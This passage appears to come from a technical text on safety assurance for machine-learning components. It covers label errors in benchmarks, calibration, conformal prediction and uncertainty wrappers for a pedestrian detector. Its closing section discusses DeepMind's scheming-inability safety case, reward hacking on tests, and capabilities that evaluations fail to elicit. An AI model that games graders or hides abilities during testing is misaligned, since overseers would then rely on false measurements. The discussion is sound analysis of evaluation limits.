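Suppose the detector sorts image patches into those with a pedestrian and those without. It has a true error rate of 0.1%, exactly its target. Labellers get 1% of the patches wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. With only two possible answers, the test counts an error whenever either the detector or the label is wrong, but not both:

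measured error = 0.1% × 99% + 99.9% × 1% ≈ 1.1%

This is eleven times the target, and it hardly depends on how accurate the detector is. A perfect detector would score 1.0%, and one with twice the permitted error rate would score 1.2%.

The team could subtract the label errors only if it knew their rate very precisely. If the rate might be from 0.9% to 1.1%, the detector's true error rate could be from zero to 0.2%. Estimating the label error rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence would take a random sample of about 38,000 patches, relabelled without mistakes.

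Reviewers can save much work by re-examining only the patches on which the detector and the labels disagree, which would be about 1,098 in a test of 100,000. Careful reviewers would find that the detector was wrong on 99 of these and the label on 999. They would miss only the one patch on which both were wrong.

That remedy fails when the detector and the labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose the detector is again wrong on 100 of 100,000 patches, but 80 of those show partly hidden pedestrians whom the labellers also missed. All the other labels are correct. Only 20 errors show up in the test, so the measured error rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. Reviewers who re-examine those 20 disagreements will find that the label is right every time, and may conclude that the labelling is very accurate.

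Both results follow from one formula for tasks with two answers:

measured error = detector error rate + label error rate − 2 × rate at which both are wrong

The measured error is lower than the true error when the detector repeats more than half of the label errors. This is a realistic risk with people who are hard to see, like the distant woman in the rain, because labellers overlooked similar people in the development data.

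### What audits have found

In the best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used a model's predictions to flag labels that were probably wrong, then showed flagged examples to five online workers each. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this rule, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. These figures are lower bounds because the workers checked only flagged labels.

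The workers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels but agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428. For the rest, about half, they saw both the labelled object and the suggested one, saw neither, or reached no majority, so these "errors" had no single agreed correction. Northcutt and colleagues also found that, on mislabelled examples, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. A larger network can therefore learn the labellers' habits along with the task.

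In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a standard set of street scenes. The original labels marked 896 pedestrians. Under strict criteria, which excluded very small figures, doubtful cases and regions the original labellers had marked to be ignored, 18% of pedestrians had missing or badly placed labels. Looser criteria raised the share to 49%. They also tested software that looks for label errors by comparing labels with a detector's output. It missed up to 66% of the errors, mainly because the detectors had missed those people too.

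*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit that relabelled four image collections by asking at least 11 people about each object. Experts who checked samples of the images found that the original labels missed between 11% of visible objects (in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes) and 42% (in KITTI). The new labels still missed 4% to 12%.

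The fuller labels changed the detectors' scores greatly. On KITTI, RT-DETR-L's average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 out of 100. Grounding DINO, a general detector that takes its targets from a text prompt, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its "false" detections had been real objects. A fall like RT-DETR-L's would be expected if the detector had learned to overlook the same objects as the labellers. But the new labels also cover regions that KITTI's creators had chosen to ignore, so part of the fall comes from the harder task.

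Answer keys for other kinds of AI have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which automatic tests, instead of human labels, decide whether a solution is correct. Three experts reviewed every problem before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one model often failed, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The audit targeted suspicious problems, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set, but the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the set. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now marks the benchmark as flawed.

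Automatic tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review solutions that had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

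### Scoring against several opinions

When labellers disagree, developers usually take the majority's answer. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, object that an image which six of ten experts call positive then counts the same as one on which all ten agree. They propose scoring against the share of experts who chose each answer. For a pedestrian detector, this gives:

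miss rate = (sum of *p* over the missed boxes) ÷ (sum of *p* over all boxes)

Here *p* is the share of labellers who say that a box contains a pedestrian. Suppose all labellers say so for 900 boxes, of which the detector misses 27. For another 100 boxes, only 40% of them say so, and the detector misses 70 of those. The miss rate depends on how the team treats the disputed boxes:

| Treatment of the 100 disputed boxes | Miss rate |
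|---|---|
| Follow the majority and leave them out | 27 ÷ 900 = 3.0% |
| Count each as 0.4 of a pedestrian | 55 ÷ 940 = 5.9% |
| Count each as a pedestrian | 97 ÷ 1,000 = 9.7% |

The detector meets the 7% limit in the first two rows and fails in the third. The middle figure, 5.9%, is a sensible estimate if the boxes show blurred shapes and about 40% of such shapes are people. If the boxes show children on scooters, every box contains a child, and 5.9% is only an average of the results under two definitions.

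*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) applied a more elaborate version to photographs of skin conditions. For each case, several dermatologists chose the likely diagnoses from 419 possibilities and ranked them. A statistical model then generated 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the rankings, and the researchers scored each classifier against all 1,000 sets.

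In one case, six dermatologists were split mainly between a haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One classifier's list of three diagnoses omitted melanoma and included the most probable condition in 70% of the generated sets, while a list with both conditions included it in all of them. A conventional test would have compared both lists with a single "correct" diagnosis. Across the data set, at least a quarter of the cases had significant uncertainty about the top diagnosis, and a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4% between the most and least favourable sets.

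These results depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists, which is a setting in the statistical model. With another model, the first list's 70% fell to 52%. Stutz and colleagues also separate uncertainty that more annotators would reduce from uncertainty inherent in the case. For example, asking a hundred dermatologists could show precisely that opinion is evenly divided, but the diagnosis would still be as doubtful as before.

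Reporting disputed and undisputed cases separately avoids some of this modelling. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists with the majority label of five others on 500 chest X-rays. The three matched the majority 95% of the time where the five had agreed, but only 63% where they had split three to two. Disagreement also made weak models harder to detect. At recognising devices such as tubes in the chest, the radiologists beat two leading AI models by more than 22 points on undisputed images, but the models scored slightly higher than the radiologists on the most disputed images.

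Test results for a pedestrian detector are therefore clearest on people whom every labeller recognises. But a team that drops the disputed images may drop people at dusk or behind parked cars, whom the detector is most likely to miss. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started from 716 cases and kept only the 318 whose photographs all three dermatologists considered good enough to assess. That is reasonable for comparing models with doctors, but the results give little evidence about performance on the excluded photographs.

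### Recording and assessing label gaps

Mistaken and disputed labels need separate records, because different actions would close them:

| | Missing labels | Disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion affected | Asserted solution: the test labels show who was there | Asserted context: the definition settles whom the 7% limit covers |
| Missing knowledge | How many people both the labellers and the detector overlooked | The miss rate under each reasonable definition |
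| Possible counter-evidence | People found by another sensor who have neither a label nor a detection | A reasonable definition under which the miss rate exceeds 7% |
| Response | Relabel a random sample; compare it with another sensor | Report results with and without the disputed cases |
| What would close it | An acceptable miss rate on corrected labels | A decision on whom the car must protect, and an acceptable miss rate for them |

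An audit sample should be random, because a search guided by a detector misses the errors that the detector shares with the labellers. It should also be large enough to examine each group separately. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* warns that labelling errors may be concentrated in particular classes, so an overall rate of 1% could hide a rate of 20% for wheelchair users. The people relabelling the sample also need enough time and clear questions. In the 2025 KITTI audit, Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling introduced more errors than it removed.

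*Cohen's kappa* is a common statistic for agreement between two labellers. It corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers each mark 2% of patches as pedestrians and agree on 98% of all patches, *κ* is only 0.49, because they would agree on about 96% by chance. Lionetti and colleagues cite a similar value, about 0.5, for specialists examining tissue from 60 melanoma cases, although doctors treat tissue examination as the gold standard.

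If every labeller missed a person, agreement statistics cannot reveal the error, but another sensor may. Suppose a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects 800 real people in the test scenes, and the labels include 760 of them. The labellers then found about 95% of the people present. If they marked 900 people in total, the labels omit about 47. This estimate assumes that the lidar and the labellers miss different people. A lidar mounted beside the camera would also miss people hidden behind a parked van, so the true number of omissions would be higher. A lidar across the street would be a better reference because it could detect some of the people hidden from the camera.

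Independent references can also conflict. *The problem with the ‘truth’* describes how scans, surgery and tissue samples often give different answers about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the womb's lining grows elsewhere. They conflict partly because they detect different things. Similarly, a lidar might record a shop mannequin as a person. Lidar can help establish that a boy was in the road, but not whether a boy on a scooter counts as a pedestrian.

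### Careless labelling or a vague concept

Low agreement has at least three possible causes: labellers were careless, the image was unclear, or the definition was vague. Giving people the same images again a week later helps to distinguish these causes. Labellers who often contradict their own earlier answers are probably hurrying or guessing. If they agree when given extra time and a larger picture, carelessness was the likely cause. Otherwise, the image may lack the information they need. Labellers who repeat their own answers but contradict one another are probably following different rules.

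The pattern of disagreements can also help distinguish careless mistakes from an unclear definition. Careless mistakes tend to be scattered, although tired labellers miss small figures more often than large ones. If most disagreements involve scooters and bicycles, the team should check the definition before blaming the labellers. The concept may still be clear but poorly explained in the instructions.

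Splitting a labelling question into parts can show where annotators disagree. In the 2025 KITTI audit, some annotators answered "Is the object a pedestrian?" while others answered separate questions about whether it was a real human and what the person was doing. The separate questions reduced the average width of the label's 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.29, but required twice as many answers. If annotators agree that they see a human but disagree about whether the human is a pedestrian, a sharper camera will not resolve the disagreement.

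High agreement among annotators is weaker evidence of good labels than it seems, because annotators tend to confirm a suggested answer. In the 2026 audit, Penquitt and colleagues hid the suggestion from some annotators. They found that showing it raised the share who chose it by almost 17 percentage points for kitchen objects, but they found no such effect for KITTI.

Annotators can also agree because they are not asked the difficult question. The KITTI audit calculated the probability of a pedestrian by multiplying the share of annotators who saw a real human by the share who said the person was standing, walking or running. If all of them correctly report that a wheelchair user is a sitting human, the calculated probability is zero.

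## Calibrated and conformal estimates as evidence

Labelled images can show how far to trust the detector's scores as well as how many people it misses. If the detector gives a figure at the kerb a score of 0.8 and the figure is a person, nobody can tell from that case alone whether 0.8 was the right score. Kläs points out that testers can check a single prediction but not a single uncertainty estimate. They have to compare many estimates with the errors in the same group of predictions.

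*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a pedestrian detector is calibrated, about 80% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are real pedestrians.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. Testers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that are correct:

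calibration error = sum over bins of (share of detections in the bin) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose 700 of 1,000 detections have a score of 0.9, and 85% of those are correct. The other 300 have a score of 0.6, and 70% of those are correct. The calibration error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.065. This formula uses only the size of each gap between score and accuracy, although a score that is too high may cause needless braking and one that is too low may cause late braking.

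The measured calibration error also depends on the number of bins, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that tiny changes in the scores can change the error sharply. Suppose half of all images show a pedestrian. A detector that scores every image 0.5 has a calibration error of zero. If it instead scores images with a pedestrian 0.51 and the others 0.49, it is slightly more useful, but its calibration error with ten equal bins is 0.49. With five equal bins, both scores fall in the same bin and the error is zero again. A safety case that cites this measure should therefore state the bins.

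*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. The most effective remedy was often *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the number using data kept out of training. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites later work in which newer designs, such as Vision Transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated.

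### Calibrated but useless

If 2% of image patches contain a pedestrian, a detector that scores every patch 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its output is the same whether or not the patch contains a pedestrian. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives a similar example with a base rate of 60%.

Predictions also need *sharpness*, which *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) relates to how much information they carry. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and sharpness. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a pedestrian, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The useless detector has a Brier score of 0.0196. Another calibrated detector that gives 2% of patches a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of about 0.002 would have a Brier score of 0.0038.

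For object detectors, testers usually calculate calibration only for the boxes that the detector reports. A detector that reports 50 of 100 pedestrians with accurate scores counts as well calibrated even though it misses the other 50. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that calibration work largely ignores such misses and that detectors give no explicit uncertainty for the area outside their boxes. It calls the lack of suitable methods a major safety gap. Good calibration is therefore better evidence about ghost braking than about missed pedestrians.

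Detectors built on transformers, a type of neural network, can make several predictions for one person, and training pushes the duplicates' scores towards zero. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) warns that a near-zero score may therefore belong to an object the detector is unsure about or to a duplicate prediction of a pedestrian who is clearly there. A planner that uses a duplicate's score as the probability that a person is there could badly underestimate the danger.

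### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain step by step. Suppose the detector gives each object a probability of being a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, and the team accepts an error rate *α* of 0.1:

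1. Choose a score that is high when the detector is badly wrong. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label.
2. Calculate this score for *n* labelled examples that were not part of the training data. These examples are the *calibration set*.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *q*.
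4. For a new object, put every label whose score would be at most *q* into the *prediction set*.

With 1,000 calibration examples, the position is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the team takes the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An object that the detector rates as 70% pedestrian, 25% cyclist and 5% other gets the set "pedestrian or cyclist".

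The guarantee is:

probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − *α*

The guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution, provided that the calibration examples and the new example are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled them. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest 901 is 901 ÷ 1,001, or just over 90%.

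The guarantee holds for any model, including a terrible one. If the scores are random noise, the sets are random collections of labels, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on a statistics blog, also distinguishes the validity of the sets from their usefulness. A safety case should therefore report the size of the sets along with their coverage.

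A related method, *conformal risk control*, can limit misses directly. The team lowers the detector's threshold for reporting a pedestrian until the miss rate on the calibration images is slightly below the limit. For a limit of 7% and 1,000 images, Angelopoulos and Bates' formula gives a target of 7% − 93% ÷ 1,000 = 6.907%. The expected miss rate on new exchangeable images is then at most 7%. Lowering the threshold also increases false detections, so the car may brake unnecessarily more often.

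### The luck of one calibration set

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, but the team has only one. With 1,000 independent examples, the coverage from a given set follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution and usually lies between 0.88 and 0.92. Almost half of all such sets give less than 0.90. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) observes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

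With a small calibration set, coverage is more likely to fall well below its target by chance. With 50 examples, about one set in 25 gives coverage below 82%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this weakness for *surrogate models*, which replace computationally demanding calculations in science and engineering. Conformal prediction is the standard approach for these models.

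If the team uses the 916th smallest of the 1,000 scores instead of the 901st, it can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%. This requires the examples to be independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Consecutive images of the same pedestrian are not independent.

Conformal prediction also doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to support a very low failure rate. For 99.9% coverage, the team needs at least 999 calibration examples and, with only that many, must use the largest score as its threshold. Even then, about 14% of calibration sets would give coverage below 99.8%, meaning more than twice the permitted failure rate. To be 95% confident of 99.9% coverage, the team needs about 3,000 examples, which is also how many failure-free encounters it would need to show the same limit by direct testing.

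### People without coverage

An average of 90% can hide a group with no coverage at all. If a group makes up 2% of inputs and its sets never contain the correct label, overall coverage is still 90% as long as the other inputs have 91.84%:

0.98 × 91.84% + 0.02 × 0% = 90%

If a detector's conformal prediction sets contain the true class for 95% of objects overall, and only 2% of the objects are pedestrians, the sets could miss the true class for every pedestrian. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

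Calibrating each class separately gives a coverage guarantee for pedestrians as a whole. The team calculates a threshold from the pedestrians in the calibration set and uses it to decide whether to include "pedestrian" in a new object's prediction set. On average, at least 90% of pedestrians then have "pedestrian" in their prediction sets. But if wheelchair users make up 2% of pedestrians, the label could still be missing from all of their prediction sets.

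Barber and colleagues recount proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that the ideal guarantee, one that holds for every individual input, is impossible in any useful form without further assumptions. For a numerical prediction such as distance, a method that gave this guarantee for every possible distribution would have to produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost any input that varies continuously. This is because the calibration set almost never contains exactly the same input, and without assumptions the correct answer could behave differently for that input.

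Barber and colleagues then asked whether a method could guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size. A simple solution is to demand much higher coverage overall. To guarantee 90% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least 2% of inputs, the overall failure rate must be at most 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%, which means 99.8% coverage and usually very wide intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions.

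The team can get guarantees for groups it names in advance. For example, it can add "wheelchair user" as a label and calibrate it separately. Nine examples are enough for an average coverage of 90%, but about 13% of calibration sets of that size would give coverage below 80%. The team also has to think of the group and find enough of its members.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An *uncertainty wrapper* puts an upper bound on the chance that a particular prediction is wrong. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced the idea with traffic sign recognition as their example. The wrapper treats the network as a black box and can use information that the network lacks, such as a reading from a rain sensor. For a pedestrian detector, the developers would:

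1. choose factors that affect detection, such as distance, rain and darkness;
2. train a decision tree that divides the driving conditions into groups with similar failure rates;
3. count the failures in each group on separate, representative calibration data, and calculate an upper bound at a chosen confidence level;
4. add an estimate of the chance that the car is outside its intended scope, based for instance on its GPS position.

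The upper bound on a group's failure rate depends on how many calibration images the group contains. If the detector fails on 20 of 1,000 images in a group, the failure rate is 2% and the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8%. With four failures in 200 images, the rate is the same but the bound is about 7%. The confidence level applies to each group separately, so in a tree with 100 groups, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be almost 10%.

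*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* tested a wrapper on pedestrian detection in simulated street scenes. The researchers used about 400,000 examples for calibration, another 400,000 for evaluation, and a confidence level of 99.99%. They split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

The variance, which depends only on how often the detector is wrong, was 0.203. Resolution, which measures how well the estimates separate easy cases from hard ones, was 0.082, so the wrapper accounted for about 40% of the variance. Unreliability, which measures how poorly the estimates are calibrated, was only 0.0007. Overconfidence, the part of unreliability that comes from underestimating the error rate, was below 0.000001.

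A decision tree's estimate can change abruptly when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, so the researchers also tried five smoother alternatives. A random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 compared with 0.122). A team that looked only at the Brier score would therefore have chosen the random forest, although its overconfidence of 0.059 was about 80,000 times the single tree's and made it more dangerous.

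*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests wrappers on series of ten images of the same traffic sign, with added effects such as rain, darkness and dirt. The network misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. A wrapper that took the whole series into account could bound the chance of error at 0.72% in 65.9% of cases, with 99.9% confidence. Multiplying the uncertainties of the separate images gave highly overconfident results, because it treats the errors as independent even though a problem such as a dirty lens affects every image in a series.

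*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied wrappers at 99% confidence to networks that classify blood cells. For one cell type, the best wrapper had a Brier score of 0.0028, compared with 0.0031 for a basic one. The 2.3 million cells in the calibration data came from only 33 donors. If cells from one donor resemble each other, a bound that treats them as independent will be too low for some new donors.

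Both the traffic sign test and the blood cell test left out the estimate of whether an input is outside the intended scope, because all their data came from within it. The results are therefore good evidence for wrappers within that scope, but they don't show how wrappers handle inputs outside it.

Conformal prediction and uncertainty wrappers suit different tasks. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found that wrappers were the most reliable way to estimate the uncertainty of single predictions, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. Combining the two produced the best prediction sets, which adapted better to difficult inputs and came closer to equal coverage across them. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* describes a German specification, public since January 2024, that lists requirements for estimating uncertainty in machine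 learning and uses wrappers as an example. Kläs was deputy chairman of the project, so the specification is not an independent endorsement of wrappers.

### The claim and its deficits

A successful conformal test supports a narrow claim: for objects drawn and labelled in the same way as the calibration set, the prediction set contains the recorded label at least 90% of the time on average. A wrapper supports a similar claim about the failure rate in each group of conditions, at a stated confidence level. To get from either claim to a safe vehicle, the argument needs further assertions, and each can leave a deficit:

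| Deficit | Assertion affected | Possible counter-evidence | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | Asserted context: the calibration images match what the car will meet | Low coverage on freshly labelled road images | Acceptable coverage on fresh samples, until conditions change again |
| Label quality | Asserted solution: the recorded labels are correct | People whom the labellers overlooked | Acceptable coverage on independently checked labels |
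| Dangerous subgroups | Asserted inference: good average coverage means good coverage where a failure could kill | Low coverage for people with hidden legs | Acceptable coverage for each named group; nothing known for the rest |
| Use by the planner | Asserted inference: sound estimates lead to safe driving | The car keeps its speed although the set includes "pedestrian" | Acceptable results from tests of the whole vehicle |

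Label errors matter most when the target is strict. If 1% of labels are wrong, a guarantee of 99.9% coverage for the recorded label ensures only 98.9% coverage for the true one, so the failure rate could be eleven times the stated limit. People who are neither labelled nor detected weaken the safety argument even more, because they never enter the calibration set.

The planner can also use a good estimate badly, and better calibration would not correct that. *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision system for two vehicles driving close together. A network reads speed-limit signs and estimates the probability that its reading is correct. A *Bayesian network*, which models how probabilities depend on one another, combines this estimate with speeds and distances to choose among six states, such as "continue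 driving" and "brake to a stop". It normally chooses the most probable state, though the designers can favour the more safety-critical one when two are about equally likely. If the system gave "continue" 60% and "brake" 40%, it would continue despite an alarming 40% chance of needing to brake.

### Coverage under changed conditions

Calibration often deteriorates when conditions change. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. YOLO detectors, however, stayed well calibrated in all conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that recalibration is difficult without labels from the new conditions, because methods such as temperature scaling assume that the data have not changed.

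Recalibration may also not improve the detector itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. The paper also says that two earlier methods set their thresholds on familiar data and then used them in changed conditions, so neither guaranteed a miss rate in those conditions.

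If the team knows how the mix of inputs has changed, it can weight the calibration scores much as it would reweight test results. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this reduces the effective size of the calibration set. If night scenes make up 5% of the calibration set but 30% of encounters on the road, a set of 1,000 examples has an effective size of only about 430 after weighting.

Some guarantees still apply when the data distribution changes in an unknown way, but they depend on the size of the change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop a long calculation. Its coverage falls by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose coverage is 91% by day and 71% at night, for an overall 90%.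 If only the share of night scenes changes, from 5% to 30%, the distance is 0.25 and the guaranteed coverage falls to 65%, while actual coverage would be 85%. The bound is valid but too loose to be much use, and on a real road the team would have to estimate the distance.

*C-GRPO* (2026) tested a similar bound on a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88%. On much harder science questions, coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum. This is encouraging, but because the minimum is loose, the result does not show that coverage stayed near 88%.

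Other methods use unlabelled data from the new conditions. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on labels that the classifier itself assigns to the new images. The paper derives a lower bound on coverage for cases where the appearance of each class changes by a limited amount. In tests on three standard image collections, the method lost less coverage but produced larger prediction sets. A pedestrian detector's own labels would be least reliable for the people it already tends to miss. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) instead adjusts the uncertainty estimates of three-dimensional object detectors according to the density of similar features.

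*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a conformal guarantee may fail once a control system starts using the new safety margins, because the system then behaves differently, which changes the data. For example, a car that slows whenever "pedestrian" is in its prediction set may encourage more people to cross in front of it. The paper's method allows for this change when it sets the margins.

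### Reliance on the guarantees in safety cases

Safety cases for vehicles do not yet appear to rely on conformal guarantees. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* is among the closest work. It uses a safety-case pattern for the object detector in an automated parking system and expresses the pattern's goals and evidence in a formal language. Kläs and colleagues' argument about stop signs also uses runtime estimates.

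There is a good case for using these methods, since they work with any network and replace unsupported scores with counts on data kept out of training. Domain experts can also read a wrapper's decision tree and object if a group makes no sense. One objection, which Barber and colleagues raise about patients, is that good average coverage does little for a pedestrian if the car fails for people like them. Exchangeability is also hardest to defend on public roads, where the weather, the streets and the people keep changing.

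The weight the evidence deserves depends on where the vehicle drives. In a single car park with fixed lighting and low speeds, the operator could label a new random sample every month and check coverage for each known group. A robotaxi company entering a new city would have no such sample on its first day, and its old calibration set would support claims only about the streets where that data was collected.

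## Sources of uncertainty in general-purpose models

Classifications of uncertainty in machine-learning components, such as Czarnecki and Salay's seven factors and Kläs and Vollmer's three classes, assume that the component has a bounded domain (e.g. rural roads in daylight), a fixed task (finding pedestrians) and a known type of output (bounding boxes with confidence scores). They also assume that the component behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

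A general-purpose model, such as a frontier language model, can break all four assumptions. Suppose the company also gives such a model access to its code so it can fix bugs in the car's braking software. The model reads files, runs programs and writes changes. A model that acts through tools in this way is usually called an *agent*. Engineers soon use the same model to summarise accident reports and plan tests.

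### Open-ended use

The nearest existing categories, the operational design domain and Kläs's scope compliance, both require a boundary on intended use. SMIRK's developers could define theirs with a short list of roads, weather and speeds, but a developer who offers a model for any task people can describe can exclude almost nothing.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difficulty. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. This is an *inability argument*, which rests on the model lacking the ability to cause a certain harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a control argument, that safeguards would stop a capable model, and a trustworthiness argument, that a capable model would not try to cause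 the harm.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the safety case for three months. They could not tell whether "the AI model" included its tools, long-term memory and surrounding software. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

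Better writing would fix some of this, but the model's uses would still be open-ended. Burton and Herd's acceptance condition requires the probability of each input. A team can estimate how often a vehicle will meet pedestrians by counting them on the street, but it cannot count uses that people will invent once they have the model. The semantic gap also grows, because nobody can state in advance what being careful means for every job.

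The harm an error does also depends on where people deploy the model. The reviewers point to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and to a bad software release in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both incidents required only access to a sensitive system and a failure of ordinary checks, without the stealth that DeepMind's argument treats as necessary for severe harm. The car company can therefore restore part of the missing boundary by limiting the agent's access, for instance by letting it propose changes to the braking software but not release them.

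### Ability that testing did not bring out

A poor test of the pedestrian detector may hide its mistakes, but the team can at least treat a low score as a warning. In an inability argument, a low score is taken as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability, so a poor test that lowers the score makes the model look safer.

Uncertainty about what a general-purpose model can do is closest to epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind may not reduce it. A score measures what the model did with the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the testers gave it, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have a 60% chance of seeing no success, while a user who tries 200 times will almost certainly get one. Testers can account for repeated attempts statistically, since 300 failures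 in a row would limit the success rate to about 1% per attempt. But that limit holds only for the way they prompted the model, and some users will search for a better prompt that no tester tried.

A score can also be too high. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models increasingly cheat on tests through *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. A score is a lower bound on ability only if the model got it without cheating, and faulty benchmark answers can make it too high or too low.

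DeepMind used stand-in tasks to test for stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running). According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the results gave only weak confirmation that the model lacks these abilities at the level that matters in deployment. This judgement came from comparing how likely the results would be if the model lacked the abilities and if it had them. For example, if a model without an ability fails the tasks 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time because the tasks imitate real work poorly, a failure should raise the estimated chance that the model lacks the ability from 50% to only 61%. The two reviewers who made the comparison found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

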